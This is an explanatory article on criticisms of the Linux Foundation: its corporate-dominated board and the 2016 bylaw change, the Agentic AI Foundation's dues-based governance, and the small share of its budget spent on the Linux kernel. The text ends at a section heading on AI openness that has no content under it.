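# Criticisms of the Linux Foundation as a corporate-dominated open-source body

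## What the Linux Foundation is and what its critics claim

The Linux Foundation is a US non-profit trade association that hosts open-source projects. Software is open source when its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. The standard example is the Linux kernel, the part of the Linux operating system that manages a computer's hardware and runs other software. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, released it under the GNU General Public License, which also requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share the changed code.

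The Foundation is named after Linux, but it now hosts nearly 1,500 projects, including several that AI developers rely on every day. Its dues-paying members are companies, among them Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Critics say these companies get too much in return for their dues.

### Origin

Large companies have been central to the Linux Foundation since it was formed in 2007 from two older bodies. A group of companies including IBM, HP and Intel had founded the first, Open Source Development Labs (OSDL), in 2000 to promote Linux in business computing. OSDL was best known for paying Torvalds and other kernel developers. The second, the Free Standards Group, maintained technical specifications to keep the various versions of Linux compatible. According to Stoughton's *Liaison Report* (2007) to an international standards committee, the two boards voted to merge in January 2007 and the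 merger was approved in February. Jim Zemlin, who had run the Free Standards Group and still leads the Foundation, told the journalist Bruce Byfield, in *FSG and OSDL to merge; form Linux Foundation*, that the members of both bodies "were pretty much the same companies and individuals". In its launch announcement the Linux Foundation (2007) named eight founding platinum members: Fujitsu, Hitachi, HP, IBM, Intel, NEC, Novell and Oracle. The Foundation would pay Torvalds and other key developers so that they stayed independent, manage the Linux trademark, and help Linux compete with Microsoft Windows, but it would not build Linux itself.

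### What a project gets

An open-source licence determines who may copy a project's code, but not who owns its name, web domain, code-hosting account or bank balance. Whoever owns these has power over everyone else involved, so a company will hesitate to assign engineers to a project whose name belongs to a rival. In a presentation for prospective projects, the Linux Foundation (2023) offered itself as the neutral owner, arguing that companies generally do not trust one another with such assets. The maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into a project, sign its trademark over to the Foundation. According to LF AI & Data's *Host Your Project*, they do not sign over the copyright, because the licence already lets everyone use the code.

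The Foundation invoices sponsors, keeps the accounts, handles payroll and tax filings, runs servers, organises conferences and sells training courses. By 2023 it held more than 700 trademark registrations and applications and over 1,000 project domains, and its project communities had raised more than $250 million in the previous year. In a speech quoted in *How Does the Linux Foundation Work and What Does it Do?* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2024), Zemlin described the staff as something like "the janitors of open source". The description is modest but roughly right about who writes the code. Most of the key maintainers of the largest projects, perhaps all of them, are full-time employees of member companies, according to Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive who advises the Foundation's research arm.

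To be hosted by the Linux Foundation, a project must use an open-source licence, hand its shared assets to a neutral owner, and adopt a written charter that keeps business decisions separate from technical ones. It must let anyone take part in the technical work whether or not they pay, a rule the Foundation describes as "explicitly not pay-to-play". A new project also needs at least one Foundation member and five organisations as sponsors, according to the Foundation's *Host a project*, so an individual cannot bring in a project without institutional backing.

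### A trade association under US tax law

US law exempts both charities and trade associations from federal income tax, but for different reasons. Charities fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires a charity to operate exclusively for exempt purposes, such as education, forbids it to serve private interests, and limits how much it may lobby. In return, donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income.

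The Foundation falls under section 501(c)(6), which covers business leagues. The IRS's *Exemption requirements* defines a business league as an association of persons with a common business interest, whose purpose is to promote that interest. Payments to a business league are not charitable gifts, but the IRS lets companies deduct them as business expenses if they are ordinary and necessary for the company's business.

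The dues are left untaxed so that companies are not penalized for pooling their money, as Eben Moglen (2016), a lawyer who represents free-software projects, explained in *How Should the Free Software Movement View the Linux Foundation?* Suppose ten companies each want to spend $100,000 a year on promoting Linux. A company that does the work alone deducts the cost from its revenue and pays no tax on that money. If the ten pool their million dollars in an association, and the government taxes the association on what it receives, sharing the work costs them more than doing it separately. Moglen pointed out that a lay observer might mistake the exemption for a reward for serving the public.

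Moglen also wrote that trade associations benefit only their donors, which slightly overstates the case. The IRS requires a business league to improve conditions for a whole line of business rather than perform services for particular persons, and none of its net earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual. A kernel that any company can download free, member or not, easily fits that description. But Moglen was right on the main point, because nothing in this part of the law obliges the Foundation to put the public ahead of its members' common interest.

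The Linux Foundation's *Bylaws* (2024) also establish it as an Oregon "mutual benefit" corporation. By contrast, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition and approves licences under it, is a California "public benefit" corporation, according to its *Bylaws* (2006). The Linux Foundation's members do not own it or have any claim on its assets. If it dissolves, the board must pass whatever remains to bodies that will further its purposes.

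The Foundation's lawful purpose is to serve business, so critics who complain that it does so must rest their case on other grounds. They can ask, for example, whether a body of this kind should carry the Linux name and represent open source in general.

### Members and directed funds

The Foundation has three classes of full member: platinum, gold and silver. All three must make, use, sell or standardise open-source technology, or support others who do. The classes differ in price and in their share of board seats. The Linux Foundation's *Membership Agreement* (2020) set annual fees of $500,000 for platinum members, $100,000 for gold, and between $5,000 and $20,000 for silver, depending on how many people the silver member employed. Non-profit and government bodies can join only as associates, who have no vote and in 2020 paid nothing. Individuals cannot be members, though the board may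 create non-voting categories for them.

A company interested in one field of technology can also pay into a directed fund, a sub-foundation inside the Linux Foundation with its own members, dues, budget and governing board. LF Edge (2021), a fund for software that processes data close to the devices that produce it, is typical. Its governing board manages the fund, and separate committees for the budget, legal matters and publicity report to it. Every member of the fund must also be a corporate member of the Linux Foundation. In the Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), a fund for technology that protects data while a computer is processing it, members must follow the policies of both the Foundation's and the fund's boards, but each technical project has its own charter for technical oversight of its code.

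A company that joins a directed fund therefore pays dues to both the Foundation and the fund. LF AI & Data, the Foundation's fund for AI and data projects, charges existing Foundation members $150,000 a year for its top tier. Newcomers pay $170,000, which includes a silver Foundation membership. The lower of the two paid tiers costs existing members between $10,000 and $40,000, again depending on headcount. A company with interests in AI, cloud computing and networking may pay dues to a fund in each field, so its total spending can far exceed its Foundation dues.

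### Scale

The Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 2,126 members and nearly 1,500 project communities. Elsewhere it puts the number of member companies at more than 1,400. Over the year, 100,182 developers contributed to the projects. Two years earlier, the Foundation advertised about 980 projects.

The Linux Foundation forecast revenue of $311.3 million for 2025. The largest source was memberships and donations, at $133.3 million, or 43%. It expected another $83.6 million from services to projects, $58.6 million from event sponsorship and registration, and $29.6 million from training and certification. Companies also sponsor the events and fund the projects, so the share from dues does not fully measure corporate influence. The Foundation planned to spend almost $285 million, and how much of it should go to the kernel is one of the points in dispute.

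### AI projects and the word "open"

Projects in AI, machine learning and data make up 12% of the Foundation's portfolio. The best known is PyTorch, a software library originally from Meta that researchers and companies use to build and train AI models. Ray, another hosted project, spreads AI workloads across many computers. LF AI & Data has 68 projects by its own count.

The newest part of the portfolio is the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a directed fund whose top tier costs $350,000 a year and which the Foundation launched in December 2025. It hosts shared standards and tools for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. It began with three projects:

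- the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting AI models to tools and data
- goose, an agent framework from the payments company Block
- AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving coding agents instructions about a piece of software

In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced four more projects, contributed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba, bringing the total to ten. By then the foundation had 305 member organisations, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026).

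Most of this is infrastructure for AI models. In the annual report, Zemlin used a commentator's list of the four building blocks of modern AI systems: PyTorch, AI models, Ray and Kubernetes, which manages software across large groups of servers. The Foundation hosts everything on the list except the models. Zemlin acknowledged that AI still had no open model with the standing that Linux has among operating systems.

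The word "open" is also most confusing when applied to AI models. Conventional software is open source if people can get the code under a suitable licence. An AI model has more parts: the code that trains it, the data it learns from, and the trained parameters, or "weights", which are the numbers that determine how it responds. A model has open weights if people can download those parameters, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer publishes the data and code. For example, anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download the weights of Llama 2, released in 2023, but Meta did not publish the training data, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission.

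Open-washing means presenting a product as open source, or a company as committed to openness, when it is not. Critics accused Meta of open-washing for calling Llama 2 open source, a label the OSI rejected because of restrictions in the model's licence.

### The three criticisms

Free-software advocates, who believe everyone should be free to study, change and share the programs they use, claim that the Foundation serves the companies that pay its dues and gives individual developers and users too little say. The complaint drew wide attention in 2016, after the Foundation stopped letting individual members vote for directors. Softpedia covered the change and cited the Linux developer Matthew Garrett, and Linux Magazine's *Linux Foundation Eliminates Individual Membership* made the same point about corporate members' power.

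Commentators who follow Linux claim that the Foundation spends too little of its growing income on the kernel. In a speech in Tokyo in December 2023, Zemlin joked about the general grievance, saying that developers think the Foundation's staff "take money, waste money, and take credit for their work".

The newest criticism is that the Foundation's name and reputation make AI products look more open than they are. It draws on objections by the OSI and OpenUK, a British organisation for the open-technology industry, to the loose use of "open source" for AI models.

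## Who controls the Foundation and its AI projects

Critics who say that the Linux Foundation serves its paying members usually start with its board of directors. Their argument has three premises:

1. Seats on the board follow dues, so the companies that pay the most have the most votes.
2. Directors favour the companies that employ them.
3. The board's decisions bind the people who write and use the software.

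If all three claims are true, a few dozen companies control software that everyone else depends on. The argument became prominent in 2016, when the Foundation took away individual members' votes. It also applies to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), where eight companies hold most of the board seats.

### The 2016 bylaw change

Until January 2016, anyone could join the Foundation for $99 a year and help elect two directors. According to Softpedia's *The Linux Foundation No Longer Allows Community Representation*, companies appointed fourteen, with ten chosen by platinum members, three by gold and one by silver. Information Age's *Linux Foundation causes uproar by quietly removing community representation from its board* reported that only nine companies held platinum membership, which cost $500,000 a year.

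Section 5.3(d) of the Foundation's bylaws gave individual members the right to appoint two at-large directors, who did not represent a particular member company. Section 3.3(a) barred individual members from voting for directors in general, but made an exception for those two seats. The Foundation deleted the right and the exception in bylaws dated 15 January 2016, according to The Register's *Linux Foundation quietly scraps individual memberships*. It also renamed its individual members "supporters", who kept an email address and some discounts but had no vote. The Register began asking questions after a member wondered why his recurring payment had stopped.

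The Linux developer Matthew Garrett drew attention to the change in a blog post, which the Linux news site LWN summarised in *Garrett* (2016). He suspected that the board had abolished the individuals' seats to keep out Karen Sandler, who had announced in September 2015 that she would stand for one. Sandler ran the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that provides legal services to free-software projects. The Conservancy was funding a lawsuit to enforce the GNU General Public License against VMware, a member of the Foundation.

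His evidence was the timing, which is suggestive but not conclusive. In a comment on LWN's report, a reader said he had tried to join as an individual two months earlier, and that the Foundation had told him it was reworking the programme. The work was therefore under way about two months before the new bylaws, but it could have begun before or after Sandler's announcement. That would fit either a plan to exclude her or an ordinary overhaul.

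Sandler declined to connect the change with her candidacy. In Network World's *Why did Linux Foundation cut independent board seats*, she said that funders had always controlled the board and that the community seats were "by far a minority". She said individuals could in theory pool $500,000 to buy a platinum seat. She thought the change might matter little except on very contested questions, though the board would lose the community directors' insight.

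With at most two votes, Sandler and an ally could not have blocked anything the companies agreed on. But directors also hear what the board discusses, and a company facing her organisation in court might have objected to that alone. She said the Conservancy had lost some corporate sponsors because of the VMware case.

### Zemlin's reply

Jim Zemlin replied in a statement published by the Linux Foundation that the structure of the board had not changed. The board had voted to keep its two at-large directors, Larry Augustin and Bdale Garbee, so both the people on it and the ratio of corporate to community directors stayed the same. Kernel developers would continue to appoint a director, then Grant Likely. Zemlin wrote that the Foundation had long discussed how to offer individual supporters more and wanted to recruit community directors the way comparable organisations did. He also condemned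 the sexist abuse that Sandler had received online.

Zemlin's response that the directors were the same people did not address Garrett's objection that individuals could no longer choose them. Nor did Zemlin explain why offering supporters more required taking away their vote, or why the board acted when it did. A commentary in Datamation criticised Garrett's wording as rash but agreed that Zemlin had done little to disprove Garrett's claims.

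Within about a year, the Foundation replaced the two directors with Erica Brescia, chief operating officer of the software company Bitnami, and Nithya Ruff, who ran open-source strategy at Western Digital, according to Linux Magazine's *The Linux Foundation Announces a New Board of Directors*. In March 2017 the Foundation announced another at-large director, Eileen Evans, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise lawyer who had previously sat on the board as that company's platinum director (Linux Foundation, 2017). All three knew open source well, but individual supporters had no part in choosing them.

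### The kernel developers' seat

Kernel developers still have a seat in the Foundation's governance through the Technical Advisory Board (TAB), a committee they elect. FOSS Force (2020), a news site, was therefore wrong to conclude that the Foundation had "no community representation in its governance whatsoever".

Corbet (2025), in *An open seat on the TAB*, recalled that Open Source Development Labs (OSDL), one of the Foundation's predecessors, had irritated kernel developers by issuing specifications that read like orders. The developers bargained for an advisory board and a director of their own, and OSDL agreed in March 2006.

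The Technical Advisory Board has ten members, who serve two-year terms. Anyone with at least three recent contributions to the kernel can vote, according to *2025 LF Technical Advisory Board election* (Ojeda, 2025). Ojeda reported that 265 of 1,054 registered voters cast ballots in the December 2025 election.

The TAB's place on the Foundation's board is less secure than Zemlin's statement implied. Under the Foundation's current bylaws, the board appoints the TAB's representative "with the advice of the TAB". In practice the TAB's chair takes the seat, according to the TAB's slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, an annual meeting of kernel developers.

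Corbet, who served on the TAB for 18 years, wrote that the Foundation listens when the TAB raises a matter but "rarely seeks our advice". In his account, the TAB has "almost no power at all" and works through the respect its members have earned. It also represents only one project. The bylaws reserve no seat for the developers of PyTorch, Kubernetes or any other project the Foundation hosts.

### The board today

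Membership tiers with higher dues get more seats on the Foundation's board. The current bylaws allow up to 20 platinum directors, three gold, one silver and five at-large. Each platinum member with a seat picks its own director, while hundreds of silver members share one. At-large directors must be a minority.

The Linux Foundation's annual report for 2025 lists 23 board members, including employees of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and Oracle, and Sachin Katti of OpenAI. The report labels three members as at-large: Brescia, Evans and Frank Fanzilli, a former chief information officer of the bank Credit Suisse First Boston. Ruff, now the chair, and Zemlin also appear without a member company.

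Dan Williams is listed under Intel, but he almost certainly holds the kernel developers' seat. He is the only one of the Technical Advisory Board's (TAB's) ten members on the list, and Norman's interview with him on Intel's website, *Dan Williams*, introduced him as the TAB's new chair. If he does hold that seat, 17 of the 23 directors represent member companies. Like most leading kernel developers, Williams works for a member company, but Intel cannot remove him from a TAB seat as it could remove its own platinum director.

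Elections in 2026 did not change this balance. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that in February the gold members re-elected Shojiro Nakao of Panasonic Automotive Systems and elected Yoshitake Kobayashi of Toshiba.

It is harder to show that directors favour their employers. A platinum director must work for the member that appointed them or sit on its board, and the member can replace them at any time. In a Linux Foundation announcement, Google's director, April Kyle Nassi, described the company's renewed membership as "taking a more active leadership role in the projects that define our industry".

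The Foundation's bylaws require every director to act in what they reasonably believe to be its best interests. No corporate group may have more than two people on the board. If the Foundation does business with a director's company, the deal must either be fair to the Foundation or be approved by people who know of the director's interest.

These rules guard against a director who steers a contract to their own company, but they do much less about preferences that most member companies share. Google, Microsoft and Huawei are competitors, so each has reason to stop the others from taking over a project. They have no reason to resist one another when they agree, for example if they all prefer that nobody sue companies over open-source licences. A director who votes that way can be loyal to both their employer and the Foundation, because the Foundation exists to pursue its members' common interests.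 The critics' second premise is therefore more convincing as a claim about business in general than as a claim about any one company.

### Moglen's case for staying outside

Three months after the bylaw change, the free-software lawyer Eben Moglen disagreed with the critics, arguing that communities have no stake in how a trade association runs itself and should not seek one. He wrote that it would be just as inappropriate for the Foundation's members to demand seats for their lawyers on the board of his own organisation, the Software Freedom Law Center.

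Moglen's argument depends on rejecting the third premise, that the board's decisions bind the community. The Foundation does not make legal decisions for the kernel project, enforce its copyrights or decide anything on behalf of its developers. In his view, it gives companies a place to work out what they jointly want. He considered this essential because developers and users can negotiate with the companies only after the companies have decided what they want.

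Moglen shared the critics' frustration over copyleft, the rule in licences such as the GNU General Public License that people who distribute modified software must share their changes. He wanted the Foundation to support copyleft, but expected it to do so only as much as its members did. He thought the remedy was to persuade the companies, and feared that aggressive lawsuits would confirm their doubts. Moglen also had a tie to the Foundation, which his organisation advised on export controls.

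The history of the TAB supports part of his argument. OSDL could not give orders to kernel developers, because they decided what went into the kernel, and it eventually accepted most of their requests. But one of those requests was for a board seat, so the developers evidently thought negotiating from outside was not enough.

Negotiation also works best for people who have something to bargain with. Torvalds and his colleagues could continue the kernel without the Foundation, although they would lose salaries, servers and conferences. A smaller project that has signed over its trademark and web domain is in a weaker position, because its developers can copy the code and leave but would have to give up the name. The Foundation's decisions about money and shared assets can matter a great deal to such a project, even if they never affect the code.

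This does not mean that the companies' interests usually conflict with everyone else's. Datamation compared the Foundation's services to street lights, which light the road for everyone even if the rich install them for themselves. It also pointed out that many open-source communities accept a single leader with the final word, so they can hardly condemn the Foundation merely for being undemocratic. However, contributors who dislike such a leader can copy the code and start again, but copying code would not give them a say in how the Foundation spends its money.

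### Who has a say in the Agentic AI Foundation

The AAIF, which hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), has its own Governing Board. The Agentic AI Foundation sets these terms for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Tier | Yearly dues | Say in governance |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 (all eight places taken) | A guaranteed seat each on the Governing Board |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate candidates for a shared board seat |
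| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by headcount | May nominate people to some committees |
| Associate | Free | No vote and no board seat |

Only approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can be associates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards for the American government, joined as an associate in 2026 and so has no vote.

The AAIF ties seats to dues even more closely than the Linux Foundation does. The best seats go to its eight platinum members, which together pay $2.8 million a year. Another company can become a platinum member only if a current one leaves or the AAIF raises the limit. Companies that joined at the start therefore have an advantage over later arrivals with equally large budgets.

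The AAIF's Governing Board sets its budget and strategy, while each project's maintainers control its code or specification. A separate Technical Committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals to join.

The same eight companies dominate both the AAIF's board and its Technical Committee. David Nalley, who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, writes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that the board appointed the committee with one representative from each platinum member. A start-up that wants the AAIF to host a protocol competing with MCP must therefore put its case to a committee made up entirely of platinum members' representatives.

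The AAIF's list of membership benefits does not include a vote on proposals from MCP's maintainers, however much a company pays. Some of these proposals concern security. MCP lets an AI application connect to servers it has never dealt with before, which attackers can exploit to trick users into granting access. Nalley described the maintainers' work on proposals to prevent this, including a new way for applications to identify themselves.

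Platinum members can still influence the rules under which maintainers work. Nalley wrote in February 2026 that the Governing Board was beginning to set "the governance structure for the projects under its care". Formal governance models for MCP, goose and AGENTS.md would define how each project was organised and how it accepted changes. How far paying members can direct MCP depends heavily on those rules. For example, a board that could appoint or remove maintainers could direct the project without voting on individual changes.

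Companies can also gain influence by employing maintainers, which the critics' argument about board seats overlooks. Paul Carleton, one of MCP's core maintainers, is on Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic created MCP, and its engineers' knowledge of the protocol would give them considerable influence even if the company paid no dues. Other companies can assign engineers to the work, but an individual contributing in the evenings will struggle to keep up with people who do it full time.

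### The AAIF's defence

Nalley presented the AAIF as a way to keep a few companies from controlling important AI technology. Anyone can watch the Technical Committee's meetings, held every two weeks, live or recorded. Members of every tier can take part in the AAIF's seven working groups, which cover subjects such as security and how agents prove their identity. In January 2026 Zhong Wu of Shopify joined the Governing Board to represent gold members.

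These measures make it easier to see what the largest members are doing and to argue with them, but they do not give smaller members the votes to stop it. The working groups can only make proposals to the Governing Board and the Technical Committee. Platinum members chaired the groups at the start, although companies in the lower paid tiers are also eligible to chair them.

Nalley's best example of cooperation is MCP Apps, an extension to MCP that lets tools display forms, charts and other interactive elements inside a conversation with an AI model. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, drawing on OpenAI's software and a community project called MCP-UI. ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code adopted it.

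Two direct competitors agreed on a shared standard instead of each promoting its own, which a neutral host is supposed to make possible. The agreement is also good evidence that Anthropic does not treat MCP as its private property. Nalley credited the AAIF's neutral governance, but MCP Apps came out only seven weeks after the AAIF launched, so some of the work had probably begun earlier. An agreement between two of the largest AI companies is also little evidence of what happens when a small member disagrees with both.

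The AAIF also grew from 146 members in February 2026 to 305 by October, when it announced that Ant Group, MongoDB and the Royal Bank of Canada were among its new gold members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

This growth shows strong demand for common standards, and a wide membership makes it harder for any one company to take a protocol in a direction that the others reject. But companies may join because they trust the AAIF to be neutral, or because they cannot risk ignoring standards that their largest suppliers are writing. The membership figures would be the same in either case. While total membership more than doubled, the number of platinum places stayed at eight, and each new gold member had to share its board representation with more companies.

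## How much of the budget goes to the Linux kernel

The Linux Foundation spends about 3% of its budget on the Linux kernel. In its 2025 annual report, it forecast total spending of $284,795,682, including $8,410,114 for the "Linux Kernel Project". That is 2.95% of spending, or 2.70% of expected revenue. These are the latest figures, as the Foundation had not published a 2026 report by early December 2026.

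Critics use the low percentage to argue that the kernel is underfunded, that the Foundation's name is misleading, and that the organisation has drifted from its mission. Each claim needs evidence beyond the percentage.

### Where the money goes

| Expense | 2025 forecast | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Project support | $181.9 million | 63.9% |
| Training | $21.6 million | 7.6% |
| Project infrastructure | $17.7 million | 6.2% |
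| Event services | $16.8 million | 5.9% |
| Corporate operations | $15.8 million | 5.6% |
| Community tooling | $15.7 million | 5.5% |
| Linux kernel project | $8.4 million | 3.0% |
| International operations | $6.8 million | 2.4% |

Corporate operations cost nearly twice as much as the kernel, and training cost more than two and a half times as much. However, the Foundation expected training and certification to bring in $8 million more than it planned to spend on training, almost enough to cover the kernel budget.

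### The trend since 2021

The Linux Foundation's earlier reports show how the kernel's share has changed. The *Annual Report 2021* and *Annual Report 2022* give only rounded percentages, so the kernel amounts for those years are approximate. The *Annual Report 2023* and *Annual Report 2024* give exact amounts.

| Year | Kernel | Total spending | Kernel's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about $6.1 million | $180 million | 3.4% |
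| 2022 | about $8.2 million | $255.0 million | 3.2% |
| 2023 | $7.8 million | $269.0 million | 2.9% |
| 2024 | $6.8 million | $299.7 million | 2.3% |
| 2025 | $8.4 million | $284.8 million | 3.0% |

These are forecasts, because the Foundation publishes its reports before the year's accounts are final.

Bryan Lunduke, who writes a newsletter about computing, is the best-known critic of the trend. In *Linux Foundation Drops Linux Spending to Historic Lows in 2024*, Lunduke (2024) wrote that the kernel's share had fallen from 3.4% of revenue in 2021 to 2.3% in 2024. The 3.4% was a share of spending, not revenue. Lunduke (2023) had made the same mistake with the previous year's figure in *Linux Foundation decreased Linux spending to 3.2% in 2022*. The kernel's share of revenue in 2021 was about 3.5%, so the fall was slightly larger than he wrote.

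Lunduke also wrote that kernel spending was falling in dollars. It did fall in both 2023 and 2024, but in 2024 it was still about 11% higher than in 2021. US consumer prices rose by more than that over the same three years, so the money probably paid for less work than in 2021.

In 2025 the kernel budget rose by 24%, to its highest level in the five years. Its share of spending returned to roughly the 2023 level, partly because the Foundation planned to spend 5% less overall. Its share of revenue recovered only to 2.7%, compared with 3.0% in 2023.

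The figures for the whole period support Lunduke's complaint more strongly than those for any single year. Between 2021 and 2025 the Foundation's annual revenue grew by about $134 million, while its annual spending on the kernel grew by about $2.3 million, or less than two cents for each additional dollar of revenue.

### What the percentage leaves out

The Foundation cannot freely move all of its budget to the kernel, because the directed funds control their own money. If a bank joins a fund for financial software, the kernel project is not entitled to any of the bank's payments to that fund. Projects also keep any surplus for later years, according to the 2023 report.

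Leaving out the project support line raises the kernel's share of the remaining 2025 budget to about 8.2%, compared with 6.4% in 2024 and 8.0% in 2023. This is probably closer to the kernel's share of the money the Foundation can choose how to spend. It is still a rough measure, because the report does not show how much of each line comes from directed funds and combines general membership dues, fund dues and donations in a single revenue line.

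Growth in the directed funds can help the kernel as well, because fund members generally also pay Foundation dues, which the board can spend on the kernel.

The $8.4 million kernel line may understate the Foundation's support for the kernel. According to Corbet, the Foundation runs kernel.org, the site that distributes the code, and supports tools such as b4, which helps developers handle patches sent by email. It also organises technical conferences, pays for developers to travel to them, and provides legal help. Some of these costs could be counted under infrastructure, tooling or events, but the annual report does not explain how the Foundation divides them.

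The total also depends on which accounts one uses. The Information, a technology news site, reported revenue of $177 million for 2022 from the Foundation's tax filings, while the annual report had forecast $243.6 million. The annual report combines the Foundation with its projects, so the tax filings may cover fewer organisations. With the smaller total, the 2022 kernel budget would be about 4.6% of revenue instead of 3.3%.

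### Who pays for kernel development

Companies pay for most kernel work directly by employing the developers. For version 6.15, released in 2025, LWN identified at least 195 employers. Intel's developers contributed 12.0% of the changes, Google's 6.7%, Red Hat's 6.1% and AMD's 6.0%. People working without an employer contributed 6.4%, and LWN could not identify the employer for another 8.9%. In version 7.0, released in 2026, Intel and Google again contributed the most of any companies, at 10.8% and 7.5%.

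These salaries do not appear in the Foundation's budget, and they probably far exceed what it spends. Corbet (2026) counted a record 2,141 developers for version 6.19. If 500 of them worked on the kernel full time at an annual cost of $150,000 each, their employers would spend $75 million a year, about nine times the Foundation's kernel budget. This is only an illustration, since many contributors send a single patch, but it shows why the Foundation's budget is a poor measure of the resources behind Linux.

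The Foundation employs Linus Torvalds, Greg Kroah-Hartman and Shuah Khan as fellows, who work on the kernel full time. It also pays other developers for specific tasks.

Counting only the changes these people write understates their role, because senior maintainers spend much of their time reviewing and merging other people's work. LWN also grouped the patches in version 6.15 by the employer of the maintainer who handled them. Meta's maintainers handled 12.5%, Google's 10.3% and the Foundation's 3.1%. These figures don't reflect Torvalds's final say over what enters the kernel.

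To show that the kernel is underfunded, critics would need to identify important work that nobody is paying for. Such gaps are likely in work that benefits everyone. Intel has an obvious reason to pay for software that makes its own chips work, but less reason to pay for documentation that helps its competitors just as much.

Smatch, a tool that checks source code for bugs without running it, has found many bugs in the kernel over 15 years. A funding gap threatened that work, according to Phoronix's *Bug-Catching "Smatch" Static Analysis On The Linux Kernel Under Threat*. Documentation has been a problem since at least 2006, when kernel developers asked one of the Foundation's predecessors for a dedicated technical writer. The Foundation later paid for one for a while, but Corbet wrote that the developers never really got what they had asked for.

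The kernel as a whole does not seem to lack contributors. Version 6.19 included work from 333 first-time contributors. But new contributors give maintainers more code to review, so a growing project can still be short of experienced reviewers. The evidence better supports the complaint that particular tasks are neglected than the claim that the whole kernel is underfunded.

The Foundation could probably pay for more of those tasks. It expected a surplus of $26.5 million in 2025, over three times the kernel's budget line. Directed funds keep their own share of any surplus, but a technical writer or the upkeep of a testing tool would cost a tiny fraction of the $26.5 million.

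### Whether the name misleads

The Linux Foundation spends 3% of its budget on the Linux kernel, which may surprise people given its name. To show that the name is misleading, critics need evidence of what people believe about the Foundation, such as a survey of developers or the public.

The evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests some confusion about the Foundation's role. Thorsten Leemhuis, who tracks regressions in the kernel, asked in an online discussion whether the Foundation should have a name that better describes what it does. He described himself as neither a fan nor a critic, and thought that many people in open source, himself included, only partly understood the organisation. The Information described the Foundation as overseeing the development of the Linux operating system, although the kernel's developers make the technical decisions.

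Leemhuis also pointed out that "Linux" can mean either the kernel or the whole operating system. The Foundation supports parts of the wider system that the kernel line may not cover. For example, a developer in the same discussion said the Foundation provided all the legal, technical and financial backing for the website of LVFS, a service that distributes firmware updates to Linux computers. He doubted that the service would exist in its present form without that help. Spending on Linux in this broader sense is therefore probably higher than 3%, though the accounts do not show how much higher.

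The companies that pay dues are unlikely to be confused, since they choose which funds to join and can see the budget. Individual developers and the public are more likely to misunderstand, and may credit the Foundation for work that other organisations pay for.

### Whether the mission has drifted

The Foundation has expanded beyond Linux. In 2007, when its work centred on Linux, its revenue was $7.5 million, according to The Information. In 2025, cloud computing and related software made up 23% of its hosted projects, and AI, machine learning and data made up 12%. The kernel made up 2%, half the share of blockchain.

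These percentages are based on the number of projects, not their size or cost, so one small library may count the same as a project with thousands of developers. No line in the budget shows what the Foundation spends on AI, so it is impossible to tell from its accounts whether AI is taking money from the kernel. Much of the AI money comes from companies that want AI projects. Platinum dues at the Agentic AI Foundation, for example, equal a third of the amount budgeted for the kernel.

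To show harmful drift, critics would need evidence that the newer projects have displaced work on Linux. Spending is one kind of evidence, and it is mixed. Kernel spending grew by about 37% between 2021 and 2025, but total spending grew by about 58%, so the kernel's share of the budget fell.

The opening letters in the Foundation's annual reports may also indicate how much attention management pays to the kernel. Lunduke observed that neither Zemlin nor the board's chair, Nithya Ruff, mentioned it in their letters for the 2024 report. Zemlin wrote that the Foundation was "a living entity that thrives on growth" and would keep looking for the next big technology. A year later both letters mentioned Linux, and Zemlin called it the Foundation's bedrock. But he devoted most of his letter to AI, explaining that the Foundation could focus so heavily on AI because its other work was thriving.

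The expansion is therefore a deliberate policy, and whether it counts as drift depends on what one thinks the Foundation is for. AI fits easily if the purpose is to host any technology that companies want to develop together, but most of the Foundation's current work falls outside the purpose of supporting Linux. Leemhuis pointed out that the Foundation also hosts projects promoting other kernels, some of which compete with Linux, and asked how it handles the resulting conflicts of interest.

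### Executive pay

Some critics also object to what the Foundation pays its leaders. The Information found that the dozen or so top executives named in the Foundation's tax filings had a median pay of about $705,000 in 2022, 52% higher than four years earlier. The median at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, was about $376,000, although its revenue of $168 million was close to the $177 million in the Linux Foundation's filings.

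At that median, a dozen executives would cost about $8.5 million, slightly more than the kernel line for 2022. This comparison is rough because a total can't be calculated from a median. Wikimedia is a charity, whereas the Foundation is a trade association that works with and recruits from large technology companies, so other technology trade associations would be a better comparison for judging whether its pay is excessive.

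The Foundation's defenders justify its salaries by pointing to competition for staff. In LWN's *Comments on "Linux Foundation 2021 annual report"* (2021), a user named mdolan, writing as a Foundation employee, said he received offers of "crazy amounts of money" each year to leave, but liked the work. Another reader argued that most of the Foundation's best-paid people could earn ten times as much at Google or Microsoft. A third replied that only two of the twenty people on the list, Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman, were developers, and that the rest worked in marketing and administration.

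High offers from companies would explain why the Foundation must pay well, but not why pay rose by half in four years or how many highly paid managers it needs. Neither the Foundation nor the kernel's maintainers appear to have published a formal statement on executive pay or on how the Foundation decides the kernel's share of its budget. Among the maintainers, Corbet came closest, writing that many of the grumbles about the Foundation were deserved but that it had served the community well.

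## Whether the Foundation lends credibility to AI that is not open source

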